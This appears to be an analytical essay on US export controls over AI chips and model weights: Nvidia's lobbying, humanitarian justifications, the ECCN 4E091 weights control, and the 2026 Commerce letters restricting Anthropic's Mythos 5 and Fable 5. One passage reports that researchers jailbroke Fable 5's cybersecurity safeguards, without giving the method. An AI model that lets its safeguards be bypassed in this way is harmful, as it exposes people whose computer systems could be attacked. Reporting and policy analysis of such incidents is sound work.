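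Bauerle Danzman treats case-by-case review as a sign of deal-making, because it turns each export into a negotiation that favors companies with good political connections. The rule does let officials refuse an exporter who has met every condition. But BIS has used case-by-case review for decades, including for many goods that nobody was trying to tax, so it is weaker evidence of deal-making than the route through the United States.

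### Nvidia's stake and Nvidia's effort

Interest-group theory suggests that Nvidia should have lobbied hardest when it had most to lose. The record is almost the reverse.

| Period | China's share of Nvidia's revenue | Nvidia's own lobbying spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 percent | $90,000 |
| 2024 | 13 percent | $640,000 |
| 2025 | | $4.95 million |
| May to July 2026 | 8 percent | |

The first two shares come from The Wire China, and the last from Nvidia's accounts ($7.9 billion of $96.2 billion). Nvidia counts sales by where the direct customer is headquartered, not where the chips go, so the three shares may not be strictly comparable. The 2022 lobbying figure comes from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), and the other two from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic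 y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a higher 2025 total of $6 million and reports that Nvidia had passed that amount within the first nine months of 2026.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell between 2022 and 2024, but Nvidia did not necessarily have less at stake there. Its revenue from China almost tripled, while its sales elsewhere grew even faster. By 2025 it wanted the part of the Chinese market it had been unable to serve, which Huang expected to grow by 50 percent a year. Nvidia may also have spent more on lobbying because it had a better chance of success. Companies have little reason to pay for lobbying when officials have already made up their minds, so the change in policy may have partly caused the increase in spending.

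The quarterly figures support this reading. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Nvidia spent $620,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third. The H20 reversal came two weeks into the third quarter, so most of the increase probably followed it. Nvidia's lobbying total for 2025 was only about a tenth of one percent of its H20 charge.

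Lobbying spending is a poor measure of access to officials. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler several times a day, sources told CBS News. Teter also sits on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main lobbying group, which spent a record $1.8 million in 2025. A former official of the association told CBS News that Nvidia struck out even conciliatory phrases acknowledging the government's security concerns. Nvidia's spokesperson described Teter as "forthright" and respectful.

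### The equipment makers asked for less

The three largest American makers of chipmaking machines, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, also stood to lose Chinese sales in 2022. They hired a well-connected lobbying firm and sent letters to Congress and federal agencies, arguing that the controls hurt them against foreign competitors. But they accepted that there would be controls and tried to influence where the limits were set. One person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that the companies had convinced many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible, and had kept "a ton of business in China" as a result.

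A former senior Commerce official remembered Nvidia very differently: "They wanted no line to be drawn." The official thought Nvidia might have had more influence over where BIS set the limit if it had taken another approach. In the end, BIS banned the A800 and H800.

The comparison suggests that lobbyists can change a rule's details more easily than its purpose, at least when officials are committed to that purpose. Officials who have decided to impose controls still need to know which machines matter and what they do, and companies that cooperate can present that information in a way that favors their own interests.

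Foreign competition could also explain the difference. The equipment makers had strong foreign rivals, notably ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, which could have taken sales that an American rule blocked. Nvidia had no foreign competitor of similar quality in 2022. Officials who cared only about national economic costs would therefore have treated the equipment makers more gently even without lobbying. The foreign direct product rules make it harder for foreign rivals to take those sales, but only to the extent that Washington is willing to use the rules against allies. In December 2024, when BIS expanded its control over foreign-made machines, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

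The pattern also changed under Trump. On August 29, 2025, the administration announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licenses to send American equipment to their Chinese plants. It agreed to license the H20 the same month.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues publicly that selling chips to China serves the American national interest. Huang said Chinese developers should build on American technology, which would "help make the American tech stack the global standard", meaning the chips, software and models that developers use together. Programmers use Nvidia's software to write code for its chips, and they would have to redo much of that work for a different chip. If Chinese companies keep buying American chips, they can put off switching, and Huawei loses revenue and experience that would help it improve its products. On this view, a ban protects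 Huawei from American competition in China.

Critics answer that Chinese AI companies' biggest shortage is computing power. Tang and Tran argue that H200s help these companies train better models in the short run without changing China's long-term plan to replace American chips. They describe the imports as a temporary bridge and cite reports that Beijing was allowing some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought domestic ones.

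The effect of restricting sales depends heavily on how many chips China can make. In June 2025, Lutnick told lawmakers that China would produce only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If he was right, American sales would fill a gap that Huawei could not. Two months later, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticized the Biden administration for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. If that assumption was wrong, refusing to sell would mostly drive customers away from Nvidia. The Trump administration was loosening the controls while two of its most influential officials gave opposite accounts of China's capacity.

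The dependence argument also works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent, which it mostly did not do. Because of restrictions in China, Nvidia had by mid-2026 shipped only a fraction of the H200s that its licenses allowed, and these shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue. Sales rose in the following quarter, but in November the company stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. These facts weaken the arguments on both sides, because if China bought few chips, the sales did little either to keep it dependent or to relieve its shortage.

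The rule's design also does not suit a plan to capture the Chinese market. It limits sales volume, requires lists of customers' users and adds a 25 percent tariff, terms that a seller trying to make customers dependent would not choose. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. If officials hoped to make China dependent on American chips, they compromised that aim to satisfy American chip buyers, security agencies and the Treasury.

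### Persuasion or agreement?

When a company asks for a change and gets it, it may have changed officials' minds or asked for something they already wanted to do, and the resulting rule would be the same either way.

What officials believed beforehand can help show whether Nvidia influenced them or they already agreed with it. Sacks repeatedly proposed selling more chips to China to extend American technological leadership, and the White House itself lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. This points toward agreement, although it is hard to find an official whose views Nvidia had no chance to influence. When Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025, two analysts told The Wire China that his language closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points.

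Cases where the company and the officials wanted different things are more informative. The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, and the administration never agreed. Trump had been open to a weakened version, but senior members of his cabinet opposed it. Nvidia also had to accept a tariff it probably didn't want. So its influence had limits. A skeptic might say that Nvidia asked for Blackwell to make the H200 look like a compromise.

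A former Commerce Department official told CBS News that the department's priority had shifted from national security to Nvidia's success. The official said that a handful of companies clearly linked to the Chinese military were receiving Nvidia's chips, and that no sensible licensing officer would have approved those sales. This account comes from one anonymous person, but if it is accurate, lobbying did more than encourage officials to act on their own beliefs.

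Lobbying spending alone does not predict who wins. In the quarter before lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act, Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying and Microsoft $2 million, though both lobby on many more subjects than Nvidia, which spent $1.9 million. Amazon and Microsoft still lost to Nvidia, which had the White House's support. Under Biden, Nvidia made similar arguments to officials who disagreed, and it lost, although it was also spending far less then.

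The most plausible reading is that Nvidia's lobbying helped make the H200 the chip that officials agreed to sell, but worked because Trump and Sacks were already inclined to sell something. The licensing files would be a better test. If they showed that career staff recommended refusing particular customers and political appointees overruled them after a call from the company, that would be strong evidence of persuasion. American law keeps those files confidential, so outsiders have to rely on what former officials choose to tell reporters.

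## Do humanitarian concerns change the rules or only their justification?

Officials have also defended the controls on humanitarian grounds. When BIS restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it objected that China was using AI to monitor its citizens as well as to design weapons. In January 2025 it wrote that AI could improve health care and education around the world. Concern about repression or abuses in war is a reason to withhold the technology, but concern about access is a reason to keep it available to hospitals, universities and poorer countries.

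Either concern can appear in a rule without affecting its content. One test is whether officials would still have had grounds for the same items, destinations, exceptions, review standards and listed parties without the humanitarian reasons. If so, the concern helps justify the rule but doesn't explain its content. The concern may still be sincere, since an official can care about surveillance and find that security reasons already justify the same rule.

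### The legal hooks

Congress gave officials the power to restrict exports for the sake of human rights. ECRA's statement of policy lists carrying out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights", as one purpose of export controls. It includes no similar provision for preserving foreign access to technology. Officials must consider how controls affect the American economy and the competitiveness of American companies, but it doesn't list the needs of foreign hospitals or universities. A BIS official who wants to help them has to argue that doing so serves foreign policy or American sales.

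Until October 2020, the human-rights policy that BIS applied to license applications covered only "crime control" items, such as police equipment. BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended the policy to nearly every item that needs a license, if the buyer could use it specifically to violate or abuse human rights. Officials had previously looked for evidence that the importing country's government may have violated human rights. They now assess the risk that anyone, inside or outside government, will use the item for abuse.

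This change passes the test because it altered a review standard that applies to advanced chips. But it creates no new license requirement, so it matters only where officials might otherwise approve a sale. After October 2022, the human-rights review could change few decisions on China, because exports there already faced a presumption of denial. It could matter more for a country such as Saudi Arabia, since exports there have required a license since 2023 but have not faced a presumption of denial. Licensing files are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS has ever denied a chip license on this ground.

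On the same day, BIS published a rule that added license requirements for water cannons because of human rights concerns. Congress had prohibited licenses for water cannons going to the Hong Kong police, but exporters didn't need a license to send them there, so the prohibition had no effect. BIS therefore gave water cannons their own classification number and required a license for most of the world outside NATO. It is hard to think of a military or commercial reason for that control.

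The European Union adopted its own provision in 2021 as part of Regulation 2021/821. It lets national authorities require a license for unlisted cyber-surveillance items if the buyer may intend them for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must report it. But the provision covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, which excludes general-purpose AI chips. Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls* presented the American change of 2020 as convergence with the EU, though the American review can cover chips that the European provision does not.

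### The Xinjiang listings

Human rights concerns have most clearly affected who can buy. In October 2019 BIS put 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), they had been implicated in the repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police organizations in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. Exporters needed a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumed it would refuse most applications.

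The case that human rights were a pretext begins with the timing. The Commerce Department announced the listings on October 7, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019). Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019) pointed out that a new round of trade talks with China was due to open in Washington on October 10. BIS was also increasingly using the list against Chinese companies that year, including Huawei and supercomputer developers. In *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, Baker McKenzie said it believed that BIS had never before used the list against companies over abuses that did not otherwise involve goods subject to the EAR. This new use came during a trade dispute and targeted some of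 China's leading AI companies.

But the trade talks explain at most why officials acted that week, not why they chose those names. Most of the 28 were police organizations with no commercial importance. A government that wanted leverage over Chinese AI would have gained more from listing Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent, and it listed none of them.

Later listings also fit the human-rights explanation better. In July 2020 BIS added eleven more companies over Xinjiang, nine for forced labor and two for genetic analysis used in the repression, according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020). They included clothing manufacturers and a maker of hair accessories, which did not threaten American technology. In 2021 BIS listed the spyware company NSO Group, based in Israel, a close American ally. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) named two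 companies and a ministry in Burma for supplying surveillance equipment and services to the military regime.

Rivalry with China probably made officials more willing to act on evidence about Chinese companies, but the evidence limited which companies they could list. Even if the 2019 listings were a bargaining move, the simplest explanation for why officials chose companies with a role in Xinjiang is that the legal basis for the listings required it.

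One of these listings later affected the chip controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose 28 parties already on the Entity List (a different 28) and required a license for sales to them of more foreign-made goods. For 16 of them, it cited work on supercomputers, nuclear weapons or other military programs. The 28 also included SenseTime, which was on the Entity List only because BIS had added it over abuses in Xinjiang. But BIS did not extend the new requirement to the Xinjiang police, which suggests that it chose parties for their computing ability rather than their abuses.

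### Surveillance in the chip rules

Human rights concerns had less influence on the rest of the 2022 rule. BIS wrote that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights", and it gave the promotion of human rights as one ground for a presumption that license applications would be denied. The second mention comes closest to affecting the rule's text, but BIS also based the presumption on national security, which would have been enough by itself. The exception to the presumption depended on ownership and covered chipmaking items for plants in China with American or allied parent companies.

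The technical limits don't fit the surveillance concern well either, because recognizing faces in camera footage takes far less computing power than training a large AI model. A government that mainly wanted to obstruct surveillance would probably have first restricted cameras, facial-recognition software and the cheaper chips that run it.

In a related objection about war, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that American policy concentrates on the hypothetical use of AI to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglects its present use in surveillance and in choosing targets. The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, targeting systems that it links to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. None of the three is a large general-purpose model, so a limit on the computing power used in training, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations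 in a 2023 executive order, would probably miss such systems. Khlaaf and colleagues would restrict personal data instead, because that data is what makes a model useful for finding people.

Three months later BIS used the same number, 10<sup>26</sup>, in its control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI could assist human rights violations through mass surveillance, but the rule does not control personal data or targeting software. BIS exempted close allies from most of the new chip requirements because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies could use AI to advance shared interests, not because of their human rights conduct.

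The Framework does contain one human-rights criterion that could change a decision. When an exporter notified BIS of a shipment of less powerful chips to China or another embargoed country, reviewers would now ask whether the buyer's ties to a military or intelligence organization raised "national security or human rights concerns". Without the reference to human rights, reviewers would have had less reason to stop a sale to, for example, an intelligence service that spies on dissidents but poses no threat to the United States. But the criterion doesn't mention police, who made up most of the 2019 listings, and BIS did not add human rights to the information exporters had to supply.

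### Hospitals, universities and poorer countries

Concern for access to medical supplies has changed some review standards, though not those for chips. In the Xinjiang listings, BIS reviewed medical products and some protective equipment case by case, even when the buyer was a police bureau. In July 2020, citing the pandemic, it extended case-by-case review to anything necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease. The change applied to the eleven new entries and 37 existing ones, and BIS used the same wording for the Burmese listings in 2023.

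The October 2022 chip rule had no comparable provision. It allowed license exceptions only for repairs and replacement parts, American government agencies, and certain software such as updates. BIS acknowledged that chips have uses in health care, but a Chinese hospital that wanted an H100 to analyze medical scans faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

The Framework's exception for small quantities is a better candidate for an access provision. Its yearly limit for each buyer was about 1,700 H100s, more than almost any hospital or university would need. BIS also wrote that the Framework's exceptions and other routes to approval were consistent with American policy on global development, and it mentioned medicine, climate modeling and personalized tutoring elsewhere.

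The terms of the exception suggest other motives, however. BIS justified it by saying that such small amounts of computing power did not pose a significant security risk. The buyer's purpose didn't matter unless another control prohibited it, so an advertising company could buy chips under the exception as easily as a hospital could. The exporter also had to ship directly to the final owner rather than through a distributor. That makes sense as a precaution against smuggling, but small buyers in poorer countries often depend on distributors. And the exception excluded every country under an American arms embargo, including Somalia and South Sudan as well as China.

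Security considerations explain why BIS could let small orders through, but not why it wanted to. Concern about access may have been one reason, but the desire to spare exporters paperwork and protect sales would have been enough to produce the same text. Officials' public statements don't settle the matter. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of sharing the benefits of AI with "partner countries", which could equally mean customers or countries in need.

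BIS was more specific about access when it explained why it left open model weights uncontrolled, citing small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build translation software. But it noted that no open model was known to have reached the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so a control would not have covered any open model known at the time.

The small-order exception never had a practical effect because BIS gave up enforcing the Framework in the month compliance was due to begin. That left exporters unsure whether older controls on Chinese-owned buyers still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A year later, BIS said they did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

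### The 2026 rules

In 2022, BIS gave human rights as a ground for presuming denial of export licenses. In January 2026 it dropped that presumption for H200-class chips, and its explanation mentioned neither human rights nor surveillance. This omission suggests that the presumption did not depend on human rights, since BIS would otherwise have had to explain why they no longer justified it.

The first Trump administration made the Xinjiang listings and wrote the 2020 licensing policy, so the explanation cannot be only that human rights mattered to Biden's officials and not to Trump's.

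The January rule may even weaken the 2020 policy. It provides that if an application meets the criteria of more than one licensing policy, "this licensing policy and its requirements will be applied". On a broad reading, this sentence overrides the separate human-rights review. On a narrow reading, it only requires officials to use case-by-case review where a presumption of denial would otherwise apply. Officials reviewing applications case by case can still refuse a sale over human rights on either reading, but the broad one would not require them to consider human rights.

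The known reasons for the November 2026 controls are diversion and the renting of computing power by Chinese companies, and neither is humanitarian. The exemption for recommender systems does not help medicine or research.

The older listings still affect the January rule indirectly. A Chinese buyer of H200s must screen its own customers and exclude parties prohibited under part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List. As long as SenseTime and the Xinjiang police bureaus remain on that list, the screening should exclude them, although BIS did not mention human rights when it wrote the requirement. The committee of agencies that runs the list can add a party by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

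## Why have model weights been controlled so differently from chips?

BIS has revised its chip controls nearly every year since 2022 but kept the main limits. Its only published control on model weights stayed in the EAR for 22 months, and officials never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models anyway, by writing to the company that made them. Much of this contrast comes from a physical difference between chips and weights.

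Chips are scarce, and each can be in only one place. Smugglers who take 100 chips have far too few to train a leading model, so officials can count chips, limit how many go to a country and tolerate some smuggling. Model weights are a file. Producing it takes thousands of chips and months of training, but copies cost almost nothing, and a thief who takes a copy leaves the original in place.

A quota would be useless for weights because a buyer with one lawful copy could make more. A rule has to keep the file secret instead, which is feasible only while a few companies hold it, and it has to cover how they store it. We also expect officials to review each application more strictly than one for chips, since they cannot undo a leak. Export controls can do very little about weights that have already been published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam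 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights on publication. Governments are no better able to get the copies back.

### The encryption precedent

Before model weights, the United States tried to control encryption software, which is also easy to copy and scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could export programs with 40-bit keys fairly easily, because intelligence agencies could break the encryption, but most stronger products required a license.

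In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters also printed the source code in books, which export rules did not restrict. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

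The limit hurt American sellers as well, since foreign companies could offer stronger products. Software companies lobbied against it, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, treating source code as speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most commercial encryption after a review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified officials.

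This history suggests that a control on open weights would not last long, and that any fixed numerical limit would become more costly to American companies as foreign products improved. But it is a poor guide to controls on closed weights. A good programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas knowing how an AI model works does not give anyone its weights, and producing new ones requires the chips that BIS already controls. The commercial incentives also differ, because software companies sold copies of their programs, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model.

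The constitutional argument may be weaker too, because weights are numbers produced by training rather than source code written by people. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

ECCN 4E091, which BIS created as part of the AI Diffusion Framework, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. About 30,000 H100s could perform that many operations in three months, if each chip ran 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of its theoretical peak. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular task, but not collecting and preparing data. BIS called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

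The entry excluded published weights. It also excluded unpublished weights made by training a published model further, if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or somewhat more in some cases.

Another exclusion could raise the threshold as open models improved. BIS did not control a closed model if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, every closed model trained with fewer would be free of the control, even if the open model came from China. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) reports that several Chinese open models were at or near the frontier by mid-2026. If so, Chinese developers would have freed most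 American closed models from the control by publishing their own models.

The scarcity of advanced chips also let BIS claim authority over some weights produced abroad, although weights themselves are not scarce. BIS treated a data center as a plant and the advanced chips inside it as major components, so weights trained there were subject to American law, as foreign goods made with American equipment are.

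The agency is inconsistent about how strictly it would review applications. In one passage, it applies a presumption of denial to every application, because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. In a more detailed passage, it presumes approval for destinations on a list of 18 allies and partners, and denial only for those outside it. The list includes Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe.

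Companies based in the United States or in a listed country would seldom have needed to apply for a license. A license exception let them hold weights in any country except Macau and those under an American arms embargo, provided they took specified security measures. An American developer could have stored its best model's weights in a Brazilian data center without a license, but an application to sell them to a Brazilian company would have faced a presumption of denial.

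### Feasibility, industry or security?

Feasibility best explains why BIS did not control the weights of weaker models. BIS wrote that these weights were already stored around the world and that foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would not have worked.

Feasibility only partly explains why BIS excluded open weights. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, but BIS could have required developers to get a license before publishing new ones. It decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now" and presented the exclusion as consistent with its general practice. Officials who remembered the encryption lawsuits also had reason to avoid another dispute over publishing. The exclusion gave up little control at the time, because officials knew of no open model that had reached the threshold.

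BIS openly cited the cost to industry as its reason for excluding weaker closed models. But the exclusion hardly reduced security, since a spy has no reason to steal a model that is worse than one anybody can download.

Remote use mattered far more to developers. Most customers use a closed model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The Framework put no new restrictions on either. That protected developers' main source of income, but BIS also had a security argument, because customers who never receive the weights cannot easily remove a model's safeguards.

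The exemption for employees is the hardest to explain on security grounds. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS waived this requirement for people working for American and allied companies, although employees are well placed to steal a file. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born. The requirement would not apply to those who are citizens or permanent residents, but without the waiver the companies would probably have needed licenses for many of the others.

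Overall, 4E091, the control on model weights, required little of industry. Developers of closed models earn money partly by keeping their weights private, and BIS judged that they already guarded their most advanced weights closely. Companies therefore had much less reason to fight 4E091 than the chip rules, which restricted sales that Nvidia earns money from.

The control on model weights failed mainly because it was part of the Framework. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and partner governments over the Framework as a whole. BIS gave up enforcing all of it, including the entry on weights, in May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft rule that it had earlier described as rescinding parts of the Framework, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security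 News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS finally removed 4E091, the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026. It noted that the Framework "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). In the same rule, it kept the Framework's worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips, so officials were willing to save parts of the Framework they found useful.

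### The June 2026 letters

By then the Commerce Department had tried another way of controlling models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It kept Mythos 5 restricted but offered a related model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reportedly found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards.

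The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It added that other public models could do the same work, which people who defend computer systems do routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported that point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger.

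Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could receive either model. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

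On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

Four days later Anthropic announced that the department had withdrawn the requirement, and on July 1 the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would still go only to approved American organizations, so officials kept a say over who could use it, through an agreement they had negotiated in private.

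The letter reversed several choices that BIS had made in 2025.

| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models above a published threshold | Mythos and Fable |
| Main risk | Theft or diversion of weights | Use of hacking abilities after a jailbreak |
| Remote use | Unrestricted | License required for any foreign person |
| Foreign employees of American developers | Exempt | License required |
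| Users in allied countries | License exception or presumption of approval for weights | No exemption |
| Form | Rule in the Federal Register | Private letter |

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. That provision concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign persons from every country.

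The strength of the government's case depends on what it was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the content a model produces, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are an identifiable item that someone can send abroad. When customers use a model over an API, its weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights would have affected hardly any of Anthropic's customers, though it would have affected some of its employees.

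The content of a model's answers may give the government a basis for control, because the EAR define technology as information needed for the development, production or use of an item. If a model writes instructions for attacking a computer network, and the attack involves controlled software, then sending those instructions to a user abroad could count as an export of technology. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government also has to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

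Access itself is the weakest basis for control. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a customer use software or computing power remotely is not an export if the customer receives no controlled software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting" anything controlled to the user. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, but the bill has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power.

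A defender of the letter could answer that failed or pending bills are poor evidence of what an existing law means. Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, and an agency may change its reading of a statute. But the old opinions were still on BIS's website in June, and companies had relied on them for years.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips has a somewhat stronger legal basis. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for all of it, but the chips in a Malaysian data center have crossed a border, and BIS can claim continuing authority over how their owner uses them. When a customer in Canada sends a question to a model on a server in the United States, the company sends back an answer but exports no item comparable to the chips.

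The question reached court when Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The withdrawal of the license requirement may have left a judge with less reason to decide the point.

### Why a letter and not a rule?

One reason is that the government had no general rule it was willing to use. 4E091 was still in the EAR on June 12, but officials had refused to enforce it for a year, and it would not have stopped anyone from using Fable through an API. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that a government unwilling to regulate AI safety more broadly may be left with only private directives to single companies.

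Officials' main worry had also shifted from theft to jailbreaks. In 2025 BIS wanted to prevent theft, and it could identify the models worth stealing by the computing power used to train them. A jailbreak is a flaw in a particular product at a particular time. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cannot distinguish between equally large models with weak and strong safeguards, and a rule based on it would also have affected Anthropic's competitors.

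BIS can also put a rule into force on the day it publishes it, so speed mattered less than it might seem. The slow part of making a rule is agreeing on the text, as the draft that BIS withdrew in March suggests, and a letter needs much less agreement.

The physical difference between chips and weights also helps explain why they have been controlled differently. Chips pass through manufacturers, distributors and server makers, and they keep working after the seller loses track of them. A closed model usually has one developer, which decides who may use it and can shut off access quickly. BIS has sent letters about chips too, including the ones that restricted Nvidia's H20, but those letters could not stop the use of chips already in China. Existing Anthropic customers lost access within hours because of the letter BIS sent the company.

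Hostility toward Anthropic is another possible explanation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, on June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which is hard to explain by a grudge against Anthropic. The quarrel may have made officials quicker to compel Anthropic, but they also wanted some control over OpenAI.

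Foreign users were also probably not the real concern, since an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials meant to take Fable away from everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by doing so. The June 26 letter supports this reading, because it gave access to organizations the government trusted, including their foreign employees. On this view, officials used a nationality test because of the law available to them. The Commerce Department has power over exports, but Congress has given no agency a general power to approve AI models for domestic release.

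Using that power had a drawback, as in the encryption case, because foreign customers who lose an American model can now switch to a Chinese one. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the letter, though at most its timing and advertising were, since Z.ai must have trained the model earlier. They also report that Chinese open models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before June.

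### Has pre-release access replaced weight controls?

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to rule out such a measure. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the order's main concerns as advanced cyber capabilities and other risks to national security. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers, while the Treasury Department and the government's cybersecurity agency help design the access arrangements.

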